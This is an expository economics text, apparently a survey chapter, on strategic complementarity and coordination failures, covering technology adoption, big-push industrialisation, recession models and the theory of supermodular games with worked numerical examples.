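The argument fails when firms do not know what the others want. Suppose two firms can each switch to the new standard at either of two dates. A firm gets t if both switch, t − 1 if it switches alone, and 0 if it does not switch. Each firm knows only its own t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If a firm switches at the first date, the other will join it only if the other's t is positive, which has probability ½, so the firm expects t − ½. A firm that waits can follow if the other switches, and loses nothing if the other does not. In equilibrium, firms with t above about 0.62 switch at the first date, those with t between 0 and 0.62 wait, and the rest never switch. If both firms wait, neither switches. This happens in 38 per cent of the cases in which both would gain from switching together.

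Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". The two firms in this example would avoid it if they talked honestly, since a firm that does not want the new standard loses nothing by admitting it. Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can help in general.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied users who arrive over time. The first people to choose a new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which can hold back a good standard. But newcomers have no reason to consider the users who will be stranded on the old standard if the new one wins, so an industry can also switch too readily. A temporary price cut, like the introductory offer Rohlfs described for launching a service, can also keep a rival out permanently.

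### Mobile payments in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's central bank launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money from phone to phone, in May 2015. By 2021 more than 60 per cent of adults used it, and it carried payments worth about 10 per cent of the country's GDP. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) combines records of every transaction with administrative data on users' employers, relatives and neighbours. About three-quarters of transactions were with someone from one of those three groups.

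In their model, a user's benefit at each moment is x(θ₀ + θₙN), where N is the share of people who have adopted and θₙ measures the complementarity. Adopting has a one-time cost c. If each person's x is fixed, the people who adopt in the long run are those for whom x(θ₀ + θₙN) exceeds ρc, the cost spread over time. Setting θ₀ to 0 and θₙ to 1 and treating ρc as the price gives Rohlfs' example. With x fixed, though, everyone who adopts does so at once, which does not fit the app's gradual spread. Alvarez and colleagues therefore let each person's x drift at random. This gives people with middling benefits a reason to wait for their own x to rise and for others to join, so adoption becomes gradual. For some parameter values there are still three long-run outcomes: no adoption, an unstable low level and a stable high level.

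Measuring θₙ is harder, because people whose colleagues use the app may use it more for several reasons. The app may be more useful to them, they may have heard of it from those colleagues, or they may all share circumstances that make them want it. Alvarez and colleagues studied workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and then joined firms where different shares of people had the app. Among workers who had not yet adopted it, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of colleagues with the app was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in the chance of adopting within six months, though word of mouth could still explain this.

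So they turned to 1,554 displaced workers who already used the app, for whom the effect could not come from learning that it existed. Moving to a firm where the share of users was ten points higher raised a worker's number of transactions by roughly 9 per cent, and moving to a firm with a lower share reduced it. The estimate without the full set of controls was more than twice as large, so much of the raw relationship came from other things, such as the app's spread through the country over time. The study controls for when each worker adopted the app, how much they had used it, and how heavily people at the old and new firms used it, but it cannot rule out that workers who expected to use the app more chose firms where others did.

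Based on these and related estimates, they set θₙ at twice θ₀, so the app is worth three times as much when everybody has it as when nobody does. They call this choice cautious because the data are consistent with a θₙ up to about three times θ₀.

To match the slow start, they also had to add learning about the app, which only about 5 per cent of adults knew of in a 2017 survey. With both forces, the model settles at about 93 per cent adoption in the typical neighbourhood without any subsidy. An equilibrium in which nobody adopts seems to be only narrowly ruled out. By their own condition, it requires a yearly adoption cost above 0.67 of the benefit the keenest user would get with no one else on the app, and the values they chose put that cost at 0.66. With a higher cost, the same starting point can lead to high adoption or to none. They suggest that something like this happened with El Salvador's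 Chivo Wallet, where adoption stayed low even though the government paid people $30 in bitcoin to download it.

The best policy in the model is a subsidy that is the same for every adopter and grows as more people join, because each adopter then benefits more people. The subsidy eventually reaches about half of an average adopter's own benefit and leads everyone who knows of the app to adopt it. In the 2026 version of the paper by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, the optimal subsidy still leads to universal adoption.

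Such a subsidy corrects the externality, but it need not rule out the bad equilibrium. In Rohlfs' example, an extra subscriber brings others a benefit of f − f²/2. A subsidy equal to that benefit is zero when nobody subscribes and 0.5 when everybody does, which more than covers a price of 0.16. If the government bases the payment on how many people actually subscribe, an empty network stays empty. If it promises 0.5 in advance, however many subscribe, everybody joins. In *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy*, Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026) study firms whose adoption decisions reinforce one another and show when the optimal policy makes the efficient outcome the only equilibrium. When it does not, they find that adding a temporary policy that costs nothing can restore uniqueness.

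### Other evidence from payments and telephony

A video service like the one Rohlfs imagined was later built, and Ryan and Tucker (2012), in *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, studied how it spread among the employees of a multinational firm. They inferred the value of the network from how people used the technology after adopting it, which separates that value from people's beliefs about how the network would grow. Adoption costs differed substantially between employees, so a single critical mass would describe the whole firm only crudely.

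In November 2016 the Indian government suddenly withdrew most of the country's banknotes, and some districts ran shorter of cash than others. Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, whose study Alvarez and colleagues discuss, used these differences to examine how retailers adopted electronic payments. In their model adoption is gradual because retailers get only occasional chances to switch, whereas in the Costa Rican model people choose to wait. Both models can produce a slow rise in adoption, so a slow rise alone does not show that people are waiting for one another.

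Comparisons between countries suggest that network benefits do not guarantee success. Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, report that Brazil's Pix and Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil reached nearly every income group within five years, while Mexico's CoDi is still little used, and mostly by well-off people. They attribute the wider adoption to strong network effects but also to low adoption costs, coordination among suppliers and early publicity, and three countries are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

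The gain from joining also depends on how good the old technology is. Han and Wang (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging*, estimate a model in which countries move from cash to cards to mobile payments, and find that early success with cards slows the later move to mobile. A good card network raises the payoff from staying out, which lowers D(k), the gain from joining, at every k.

### When rivals' adoption lowers the gain

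These technologies link their users. A machine that only cuts a firm's costs is different, because a rival's machine does nothing for it except make the rival a tougher competitor. Suppose four firms sell the same product, each choosing how much to produce. The price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold, and without the machine each firm's unit cost is 10 below the price at which sales would stop. The machine lowers the unit cost by 1 and costs 3.36. The gain from buying it is then

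D(0), D(1), D(2), D(3) = 0.48, 0.16, −0.16, −0.48.

Rivals with lower costs sell more and push the price down, so a firm that buys the machine saves on fewer units. Two of the four firms buy it, as in the falling profile of the four-player example. There is no critical mass to reach. If a temporary subsidy got all four to adopt, the last two would still have no reason to replace their machines when the first ones wore out.

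Firms often face both forces at once. A rival's robots may take customers away, but they may also bring more suppliers, trained technicians and tested software. Cullen (2025) reports a field experiment designed to measure which force is stronger, covering about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey. The researchers first asked firms how many competitors used robots and artificial intelligence, and most guessed far too low. They then told a random half the true figures. These firms raised their expectations of competitors' future adoption and planned to adopt more robotics themselves, but the experiment detected no significant effect on planned adoption of AI.

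On balance, then, a firm's incentive to adopt robots seems to rise as its rivals adopt them. But news that competitors have bought robots is also evidence that robots are profitable, so a firm that acts on it may be learning about the technology rather than responding to its rivals. The experiment also measured firms' plans rather than their purchases.

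## 1983–1995: Investment that pays only if others invest

A new factory can bring customers to firms in other industries, because its workers spend their wages on those firms' goods. A rival's new machine, by contrast, takes customers away from a firm. Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, used the first effect as the basis of a plan for the region between Germany, Russia and Italy, where he estimated that about a quarter of the 100 to 110 million people had little or no useful work on the land.

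Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 unemployed rural workers into one large shoe factory. They would earn far more than before, and if they spent it all on shoes, they would buy about 90 per cent of the factory's output. But they would buy other things too, so the factory would have to find most of its buyers elsewhere. If a million people instead moved into a range of industries that made most of what workers buy, they would be one another's customers. Rosenstein-Rodan called such industries complementary. He wanted a single trust to plan them all like one firm, because the trust would then profit from the gains each factory created for the others. He borrowed an example from the economist Allyn Young in which a company gives up on an underground railway because fares would not cover the cost. Another company buys the land along the route, builds the line and profits from the rise in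 land prices.

According to Alacevich (2019), economists often describe the article as "a sort of birth certificate" of development economics. Its argument is verbal, however, and does not establish when the same economy could either stay poor or grow rich. Economists took up that question in the 1980s, while others encountered a similar problem in the theory of recessions.

### Slumps as coordination failures

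Bryant's *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model* (1983) explained unemployment without relying on wages and prices that fail to adjust or on irrational expectations, as Keynesian theories had. As Cooper and John present the model, people work in a shared production process, and output per head equals the smallest effort anyone makes.

Suppose output per head equals the lowest effort anyone makes, and each person's payoff is that output minus half the square of their own effort. If everyone else's effort is 0.3, a person who does more produces nothing extra, and one who does less loses more output than the saved effort is worth. So 0.3 is an equilibrium, as is every other common level from 0 to 1. Everyone gets about 0.26 at an effort of 0.3 and 0.5 at an effort of 1, but nobody can gain by working harder alone. If four people can choose only 0 or 1, the gain from working, D(k),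 is −0.5 unless all three others work, when it is 0.5. The public good that needs all four contributors has the same pattern.

Cooper and John showed that several such theories of recession have the same structure. In each, complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for more than one symmetric equilibrium, where everyone makes the same choice. On a graph of a player's best choice against the common choice of the others, these equilibria lie where the curve meets the 45-degree line. The curve starts above the line and ends below it, so it can meet the line more than once only if it is at least as steep as the line somewhere. If a player adds half a unit of effort whenever the others each add one unit, there is complementarity but only one equilibrium.

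They also prove that when more effort by others always benefits a player, everybody prefers the equilibrium with more effort. A player in the higher equilibrium could do as little as in the lower one and still be better off, because the others do more. The player's actual choice must be at least as good as that. The ranking therefore comes from the externality, and if that is negative, as when neighbours carry weapons because the others do, everybody prefers the equilibrium with less of the activity.

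Complementarity too weak to produce two equilibria still makes shocks larger. In one of Cooper and John's examples, the firms in each of two industries spend half their income on the other industry's product. If outside demand rises by 10 units in both industries, each industry's higher income adds 5 to the other's sales, then 2.5, and so on, until sales in each have risen by 20. Within an industry, by contrast, a firm produces less when a competitor produces more. The links between industries require that firms cannot sell as much as they like at the going price, because a firm that could would have no reason to respond to other industries' output.

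Cooper and John's version of a 1982 model by the economist Diamond is a participation game. People make goods that they must swap with someone else before they can consume. If a share f of the others produce, the chance of meeting a partner is f, so a person whose production cost is e gains fU − e by producing, where U is the value of consuming. The person produces once f reaches e/U, a threshold in Granovetter's sense. When costs range from 0 to U, there is one equilibrium in which nobody produces and another in which everybody does. The equilibrium without production is a slump in which people are idle because they expect to find no one to trade with.

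### When profits are the only link

In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny put Rosenstein-Rodan's argument into equations and found that it needs stronger conditions than he and his successors had thought.

Their economy has many industries, and people spend the same amount, y, on the product of each. Cottage producers turn one unit of labour into one unit of any good, which sells for 1, and the wage is also 1. In each industry one firm can use F units of labour to build a factory, after which each unit of labour makes α units. The firm cannot charge more than 1 without losing its customers to the cottages, so a factory earns

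ay − F, where a = 1 − 1/α.

The owners spend this profit on all the goods, so a profitable factory raises sales in every other industry. If there are L units of labour and a share s of industries have factories, spending per industry is y = (L − sF)/(1 − as), and the gain from building a factory is

D(s) = (aL − F)/(1 − as).

The share s appears only in the denominator, which stays positive and shrinks as s grows. Other firms' investment therefore magnifies a firm's gain or loss but never turns a loss into a gain.

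If L = 10 and α = 2, then a = ½. When F is 4, a lone factory earns 1, and each factory earns 2 if every industry has one. When F is 5.5, a lone factory loses 0.5, and each factory loses 1 if every industry has one, because the losses leave the owners with less to spend. Everybody builds in the first case and nobody builds in the second. Each case has only one equilibrium because a firm's investment helps the others only if it is profitable, and the firm would make a profitable investment anyway. Each outcome is also the better one, given that factories charge more than their goods cost to make.

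### Factory wages

An economy can get stuck only if a firm that loses money by investing still makes investment more attractive to others. In the version closest to Rosenstein-Rodan's, Murphy and colleagues assume that factory work is unpleasant, so a factory has to pay 1 + v instead of 1. Its profit is then

y(1 − (1 + v)/α) − F(1 + v).

Take L = 10, α = 2, a wage premium of 20 per cent and F = 3.6. A lone factory sells 10 units and pays 6 in wages to make them, on top of the 4.32 it paid to build the factory, so it loses 0.32. But it employs 8.6 units of labour and pays each of them 0.2 more than a cottage would. The extra wages come to 1.72, so the factory adds 1.40 to total spending while losing money. The equations of Murphy and colleagues give these results as factories spread:

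| Share of industries with factories | Spending on each industry | Gain from building a factory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −0.32 |
| ¼ | 10.40 | −0.16 |
| ½ | 10.93 | 0.05 |
| ¾ | 11.68 | 0.35 |
| All | 12.80 | 0.80 |

The gain from building a factory becomes positive once more than 44 per cent of industries have one, which is the critical mass. Nobody building and everybody building are both equilibria. Everybody is better off in the second because they receive the profits as owners. The higher wage only makes up for the unpleasant work.

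With these numbers there are two equilibria only if F lies between 3.33 and 4. Below 3.33 a lone factory is profitable, and above 4 factories lose money even if every industry builds one. The upper limit is 1 + v times the lower one, so a 20 per cent premium puts it 20 per cent higher, and with no premium the range disappears. A country without factories may therefore be stuck in a bad equilibrium, or factories there may not yet be profitable even if every industry built one.

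### Building ahead of demand

Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways for a loss-making investment to help other firms. One depends on timing. Suppose firms build factories now and sell the output later, and people do not care when they consume. With L = 10, α = 2 and F = 6, a lone investor loses 1. If every industry invests, later spending on each industry is 20 instead of 10, and each firm gains 4. Even a firm that loses money overall makes a profit in the later period, which adds to spending when the other factories are selling their output. There are now two equilibria when F is between 5 and 10. This range narrows if people dislike postponing consumption, because firms then have to pay a higher interest rate to borrow.

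The historian John Sawyer described nineteenth-century American entrepreneurs who invested out of exaggerated optimism, which came true because so many of them shared it. In this model they need not have been irrational, since expecting others to invest is a good reason to invest. The equilibrium with more investment is better only because factories' prices exceed their costs in the later period. If the gap between prices and costs were larger in the earlier period, there could still be two equilibria, but the one with more investment might be worse.

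The other channel is shared infrastructure. Suppose factories can't sell their output without a railway, and building a factory takes 5.5 units of labour in half the industries and 7 in the rest. If every industry builds, each factory earns 10 before this cost. The railway's owner cannot tell the two kinds of industry apart, so it can charge at most 3 without driving away the higher-cost industries. The railway is worth an average of 3.75 per industry, so one that cost 3.4 per industry would be worth building even though its fees could not cover its cost.

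A railway costing 2.5 could pay for itself only if the factories are built. An industry that built a factory alone would lose at least 0.5 even if transport were free. Investors may therefore refuse to build the railway, and a government that subsidises only the railway may end up with what Murphy and colleagues call a "white elephant". One very large user can solve the problem, as Colombia's coffee growers did in the 1880s.

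One objection is that a factory in a poor country can sell abroad, so it does not need customers at home. Murphy and colleagues reply with figures from the economist Hollis Chenery and others on fast-growing economies between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In countries with more than 20 million people, growth in domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output, and even in South Korea it accounted for 53 per cent. These figures don't show whether foreigners would have bought more. The railway argument doesn't depend on domestic demand, because exporters need railways too.

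### The option to wait

Farrell and Saloner had shown that identical firms which choose in a fixed order will all switch to a better standard. Murphy and colleagues mention this result but have their firms choose simultaneously. In practice no one sets the order, and a firm that can choose when to invest may prefer to let others go first. *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995) studies this case. Each of N firms can invest once, at any date. A firm that invests pays a fixed cost and then receives revenue in every period, which rises with the number of firms that have invested. All the firms would be best off if they all invested immediately.

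In the earlier four-player game with a rising incentive, suppose that an investor's gain per period, after spreading the investment cost over time, is −3, −1, 1 or 4 when one, two, three or four firms have invested. Everybody investing at the first date is an equilibrium, and so is everybody waiting until the third. In the second equilibrium, if one firm invests at the first date, the other three still wait until the third, so the early firm loses 3 in each of two periods without bringing the others in sooner. A second firm that followed it early would lose 1 per period and would not speed up the others either. By waiting two periods, each firm forgoes a total gain of 8 compared with everybody investing at the first date.

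How much this delay matters depends on how fast firms react. If the periods are days, the firms lose two days. Gale proves that, for a given number of firms, every equilibrium approaches immediate investment as the periods get shorter. Once two of the four firms have invested, the other two follow at the next opportunity. The second firm to invest therefore bears its loss only briefly, so it does not wait long, and so the first firm also loses little by moving first.

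Delay gets worse as the number of firms grows. Gale shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the number of periods all firms wait equals the number of investors needed to make the project profitable. If 250 of 400 firms must invest and each period is a month, they wait more than twenty years. With enough firms, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests, because the first firm to invest would have to wait too long for the others.

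These results show which outcomes are possible, and immediate investment is still an equilibrium when there are many firms. Gale therefore asks which equilibria survive small imperfections. He assumes that firms see only how many others have invested, that a firm's attempt to invest occasionally fails, and that revenue depends on how many had invested in the previous period. He also considers only equilibria in which having more existing investors never makes firms worse off. Under these conditions, for any given date, nobody invests at that date if there are enough firms. A firm that invests first makes a loss in its first period, and when there are many firms it has little reason to think that its investment will lead the others to invest.

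The result reverses if an investment starts earning revenue one period after the firm makes it. Other firms can then react before the first revenue arrives, so a firm loses nothing by going first, and every firm invests immediately in every equilibrium. Gale points out that a government could therefore speed up investment by taxing away all the revenue from the first period, provided that investing remained profitable.

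Coordination also depends on what firms can see. Chen and Deb (2016), in *To Join or Not to Join*, return to a fixed order but let each player see only how many earlier players have joined, possibly with a delay, as on a website that updates its count periodically. Coordination is then certain only if there is a long enough chain of players in which each one's decision to join affects the count the next one sees. The more participants a project needs, the longer the chain must be.

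Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, tested a similar idea in the laboratory with a game like Bryant's. Almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could watch everyone's choices in real time. Groups arranged in a circle, where players could watch only their immediate neighbours, did no better than groups whose players could watch nobody.

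### Industrial zones in India

It is hard to tell whether a policy has moved an economy from one equilibrium to another, because the policy usually changes the payoffs too. An industrial zone may attract factories because firms expect other firms to come, or because it has good roads and cheap land. In *Can Industrial Policy Overcome Coordination Failures?*, Garg (2025) tries to separate these explanations with data on about 4,000 zones in India, roughly 1,500 of them with known opening dates.

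Garg first compared towns and villages that received a zone with similar ones more than 25 kilometres from any zone. Over 15 years, the zones raised industrial employment by about 60 per cent, or about 100 workers per square kilometre. Employment also rose in places up to 10 or 15 kilometres away, and in industries that the zones did not target.

Garg used an estimate of how strongly activity in one place or industry encourages activity in another to work out the underlying advantages that would explain each region's employment, and then computed every equilibrium possible with those advantages. About 80 per cent of regions were in an equilibrium with little industry, and in 17 per cent of these, an equilibrium with a lot of industry was also possible. By this estimate, about 14 per cent of all regions were stuck in a bad equilibrium, and most of the regions with little industry had no better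 equilibrium to move to.

Among the regions that were stuck, those that received a zone were about 38 per cent more likely to move to the better equilibrium over the next ten years. Garg attributes roughly a third of the zones' total effect to such moves and the rest to better conditions. The employment comparison is fairly robust, since places with and without zones had followed similar trends beforehand. The split is less certain because Garg has to compute the equilibria that did not happen, and how many there are depends on the estimated strength of the spillovers.

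### Investment among competitors

Firms that sell similar products tend to invest at the same time, but they may simply be responding to the same news. In *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers’ Investment?*, Bustamante and Frésard (2017) addressed this problem with data on more than 6,000 listed American firms from 1996 to 2011. Suppose one furniture maker is in Austin and another in Boston. The Boston furniture maker tends to invest when local firms in unrelated industries, such as shoemakers, do, because they share local information. Bustamante and Frésard used these neighbours' investment to predict the Boston furniture maker's investment, then measured how the Austin firm responded to the predicted part.

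When competitors' investment rose by one standard deviation, the average firm invested 10 per cent more. As a check, Bustamante and Frésard replaced each competitor with a random firm from an unrelated industry in the same city. They repeated this 1,000 times and found no response to these firms' investment.

In Bustamante and Frésard's model, a competitor's investment makes a firm's own investment less profitable, because extra capacity pushes prices down. Firms follow one another anyway, since a competitor's decision to build is evidence that demand will be strong. In line with this explanation, smaller firms and firms with less precise information of their own responded more. The response also appeared in markets where a competitor's expansion reduces the return to a firm's own. The version published in 2021 reports a "sizeable complementarity of investment" among competitors in a large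 majority of sectors, but this describes how firms respond to one another and does not establish whether D(k) slopes up or down.

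## 1985–1996: What increasing incentives guarantee about equilibrium

The term "strategic complementarity" also comes from the study of how firms respond to their rivals. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983, published in a journal in 1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer asked how a firm's decisions in one market affect its profits in another. Suppose that selling more at home raises a firm's cost of producing for export, so it charges more or sells less abroad. Foreign competitors that set prices will usually raise theirs too, which helps the firm, while competitors that choose quantities will usually produce more, which hurts it. Bulow and colleagues called the products strategic complements when each firm responds to a more aggressive rival by becoming more aggressive itself, and strategic substitutes when it responds by becoming less aggressive.

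They found, for example, that under strategic complements firms deliberately limit their spending on fixed costs. Equipment that lowered a firm's running costs would lead it to cut its price, and its rivals would then cut theirs.

The general theory came from work on optimisation. In 1979 Topkis introduced supermodular games, in which an increase in the other players' actions never lowers a player's gain from increasing their own. He proved that these games have equilibria in which nobody randomises, including a smallest and a largest one. Vives developed the theory for economics in papers of 1985 and 1990. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that players who only reason about one another or learn from experience also end up choosing actions between the smallest and largest equilibria. Their examples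 include bank runs, arms races, and Diamond's and Bryant's models of slumps.

With two actions per player, a supermodular game is a participation game with strategic complementarity, and the main results have short proofs.

### The smallest and the largest equilibrium

The theory allows players to differ. Suppose contributing to the public good with the rising profile costs Ann nothing, Bob 2, and Cat and Dan 6 each. The good is worth 1, 4, 9 or 17 to each player when one, two, three or four contribute. The players' gains from contributing are as follows.

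| Player | Cost | No others contribute | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Bob | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cat, Dan | 6 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The process starts with nobody contributing, and at each step everyone who would gain from joining does so. Ann joins because she gains 1 even on her own. Once Ann is in, Bob gains 1 by joining. With two contributors, Cat and Dan would each lose 1 by joining, so the process stops with Ann and Bob.

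The same procedure finds the smallest equilibrium of any participation game with complementarity. The proof has four steps.

1. Nobody who joins wants to leave later. Each player joined because it paid to do so, the group of other participants has only grown since then, and a larger group never lowers the gain.
2. The process ends. Every round either adds at least one player or adds none and stops, so n players need at most n rounds.
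3. The stopping point is an equilibrium, because everyone inside gains by being there and nobody outside would gain by joining.
4. Every other equilibrium contains this group. Players who join in the first round gain even if nobody else takes part, so they must take part in every equilibrium. Players who join in the second round gain if just the first group takes part, and that group takes part in every equilibrium, so they must too. The same argument applies to each later round.

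The largest equilibrium comes from running the process downwards. Start with everybody taking part, let everyone who would do better outside leave, and repeat. Each departure can only make the remaining players less keen, so the group shrinks until it reaches an equilibrium, and no player who has left could belong to any equilibrium. In the example everybody gains at least 2 by contributing when the others do, so nobody leaves and the largest equilibrium has all four. (Players who are indifferent stay out on the way up and stay in on the way down.)

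This also proves that an equilibrium without randomising exists, however much the players differ. Topkis's more general result rests on a theorem of the logician Tarski about rules that never reverse an ordering. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of Tarski's theorem by the same kind of climb. It also shows that with d players and N actions each, the climb can take (N − 1)d steps, which is very long when N is large. A general shortcut to the smallest or largest equilibrium is unlikely to exist. Participation games are easier because each player has only two actions, so the climb takes at most d steps.

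The proof compares groups without counting their members, so it also holds when it matters who joins. Suppose six people form two triangles of friends, with one friendship linking the triangles, and each person wants to join if at least half of their friends do. Nobody joining, everybody joining, and only one triangle joining are all equilibria. The last is an equilibrium because each linked person has two friends in their own triangle and one in the other. With an aggregate externality and a strictly rising D, identical players never split in this way.

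Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, study when everyone in a network is sure to end up making the same choice. They treat threshold rules like Granovetter's as best choices in a supermodular game and let outside influence shift people's thresholds over time. Agreement requires that the network cannot be divided into two groups whose members are all content with their own group's choice, as the members of the two triangles are. The outside influence must also be too weak to make some people always join and others always stay out, whatever their friends do.

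### What reasoning and learning can rule out

In an equilibrium, the players correctly expect one another's choices. A choice is rationalizable if a player could make it while assuming only that the others are rational, that they assume the same of everyone else, and so on. Ann gains by contributing no matter what the others do, so staying out is not rationalizable for her. Bob can work this out, so he expects at least one other contributor and joins too. Cat and Dan can work out that Ann and Bob will contribute, but each can reasonably join if they expect the other to join, or stay out if they expect the other to stay out.

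Each round of the climb from nobody joining is thus a step in the players' reasoning. Everyone in the smallest equilibrium must join, everyone outside the largest must stay out, and both choices are rationalizable for the players in between. Milgrom and Roberts proved this for supermodular games. The same limits apply to equilibria in which players randomise or coordinate on a shared signal. If there is only one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the players can find it by reasoning alone.

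Milgrom and Roberts also considered players who learn, assuming only that each player eventually stops making choices that the others' recent behaviour could not justify. This covers players who respond to the last round and those who respond to the whole history of play. In a participation game, such players' choices eventually stay between the smallest and largest equilibria.

Players may never settle down, though, if they all reconsider at the same time. In the original rising profile, where everyone's cost is 4, if two of the four players are in, those two leave and the other two join, and the pairs keep swapping places forever. This can't happen if the players reconsider one at a time. Kandori and Rob proved in 1995 that one-at-a-time sequences always reach an equilibrium in finite, symmetric games with strict complementarity, according to *“Strategic supplements” in games with polylinear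 interactions*.

Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the limits are sometimes too wide to be useful. In the original rising profile, the extremes are nobody joining and everybody joining, so the theory doesn't rule out any choice for anyone. But in several of their models of price competition, the extremes coincide, and this determines every firm's price.

Vives and Vravosinos (2024) caution in *Strategic complementarity in games* that researchers can describe most games as having complementarities if they may decide which actions count as higher after finding the equilibria. The property therefore predicts little without further assumptions. In participation games the order is usually obvious, since taking part counts as a higher action than staying out.

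### What a subsidy does

Suppose the government pays the same amount to everyone who joins. Each player's gain from joining rises by that amount, however many others join. If play starts with nobody in, anyone who would have joined in a given round now joins in that round or earlier, so the smallest equilibrium cannot shrink. If play starts with everybody in, anyone who would have stayed still stays, so the largest equilibrium cannot shrink either. By the same reasoning, a charge for joining cannot enlarge either equilibrium.

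| Payment to each contributor | Smallest equilibrium | Largest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | Nobody | Nobody |
| −1.5 | Nobody | Everybody |
| 0 | Ann and Bob | Everybody |
| 1.5 | Everybody | Everybody |

With a charge of 2.5, if everybody starts out contributing, they all leave over three rounds. Cat and Dan leave first because each would now lose 0.5 by contributing. Bob leaves next because Ann is the only other contributor left, and then Ann leaves. With a payment of 1.5, Ann and Bob join at once and Cat and Dan follow, so everybody contributing is the only equilibrium.

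A payment to one person can bring in others. If Ann and Bob are contributing and only Cat receives the 1.5, she joins, and Dan then gains 2 by joining, even without a payment. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, calls this a multiplier effect and measures it for games in which players choose how much to do. Let r′ be the amount by which a player's best choice rises when everyone else's choice rises by one unit. At a stable equilibrium, the total effect of a small subsidy is its direct effect divided by 1 − r′. In Cooper and John's example of two industries, r′ is ½, so outside demand of 10 raises sales by 20.

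Equilibria between the extremes can move down when a subsidy goes up. The original rising profile has an equilibrium in which each person joins with probability 0.48. A subsidy of 1 lowers this probability to 0.33, because people who receive it are indifferent about joining at a lower chance that others join. This equilibrium is unstable. Groups below it drift towards nobody joining and groups above it drift towards everybody joining, so the subsidy helps by lowering the level a group must exceed to drift towards everybody joining. Vives and Vravosinos report more generally that an equilibrium is unstable if it varies continuously with a subsidy that encourages the action but moves down as the subsidy goes up.

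### Which equilibrium is best

When only Ann and Bob contribute, Ann gets 4, Bob gets 2, and Cat and Dan get 4 each. When everybody contributes, they get 17, 15, 11 and 11, so even Cat and Dan, who now pay 6, are better off.

Cooper and John's argument about recessions explains why the largest equilibrium is best for everybody. If Ann, Bob and Dan contribute, Cat gets 9 instead of 4 even if she stays out, and joining raises this to 11. The same argument works for any player and any two equilibria where one contains the other.

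Milgrom and Roberts need only assume, beyond complementarity, that the payoff from the lowest action never falls as others do more to show that the largest equilibrium is best for everyone. In a participation game, the lowest action is staying out, which gives a payoff of B(k) when k others join. If B(k) never falls as k rises, neither does the payoff from joining, A(k), because A(k) = B(k) + D(k) and the gain from joining, D(k), rises with k. When the payoff from staying out is fixed, as in many models of investment, complementarity alone makes the largest equilibrium best for everyone.

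Players disagree about which equilibrium is best when outsiders lose from others' participation and some players value the new option much more than others do. Milgrom and Roberts note that in models of technology adoption, people whom the old technology served badly like the equilibrium with the most adoption best, while those it served well like it least.

Even the best equilibrium can fall short of the best possible outcome, because each participant ignores the benefit to others. In Rohlfs' network, 80 per cent subscribe in the best equilibrium, but the best outcome is for everyone to subscribe.

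### When incentives fall or change direction

In the falling profile, the incentive to join is 4, 1, −1 and −3 when zero, one, two and three others join, and all four players again have a cost of 4. If nobody has joined, everyone gains by joining, so all four join. Each would then gain by leaving, so all four leave, and the cycle repeats forever. The six equilibria are the six possible pairs of contributors. No pair contains another, so there is no smallest or largest equilibrium. Players can't rule out either choice by reasoning about what others will do, since it is sensible to join if you expect nobody else to and sensible to stay out if you expect two others to join.

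Payments also have different effects. Suppose players 3 and 4 are contributing and the government pays player 1 an extra 1.5 for joining. Player 1 now gains 0.5 by joining, so joins. Players 3 and 4 then each see two other contributors, so one of them leaves, and the payment has replaced one contributor with another.

The theory also covers two-player games with strategic substitutes if we count staying out as the higher action for one player, because each player's higher action then encourages the other's. Milgrom and Roberts apply this to two oil companies with neighbouring tracts, where a company that drills early gives its neighbour free information. Company 1 drills early most often in one extreme equilibrium and company 2 does in the other, and each company's favourite equilibrium is the other's least favourite.

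The relabelling trick fails with three players who all discourage one another, because at least two of them must have the same label for joining, and those two still discourage each other. An equilibrium without randomising may not exist. Suppose three people sit in a circle and each wants to join only if the person on their left stays out. If the first joins, the second stays out, so the third joins, and the first should have stayed out. If the first stays out, the second joins, so the third stays out, and the first should have joined. Vives and Vravosinos explain that such an equilibrium does exist when each player's best choice depends only on the total of everyone else's actions and falls as that total rises, as in the falling profile.

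The hump-shaped profile, −2, 3, 1 and −1, has a smallest equilibrium, in which nobody participates, but no largest one. The other four equilibria each have three participants, and none of them contains another. The descent from everybody reaches none of these four, because all four players would rather leave, and if they leave together, nobody participates. No equilibrium is best for everybody either. When three contribute, each of them gets 10 and the outsider gets 14, so each player prefers the equilibrium in which they are the outsider.

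### Single crossing

The proofs above do not need the gain from joining to rise at every step. Single crossing is enough, which means that once the gain is positive it stays positive, and once it is zero it never turns negative. The sequence

D = −2, 3, 2, 1

satisfies it, although the gain falls after the first other participant. A player joins if at least one other does, just as with a rising sequence, so the smallest and largest equilibria are again nobody and everybody.

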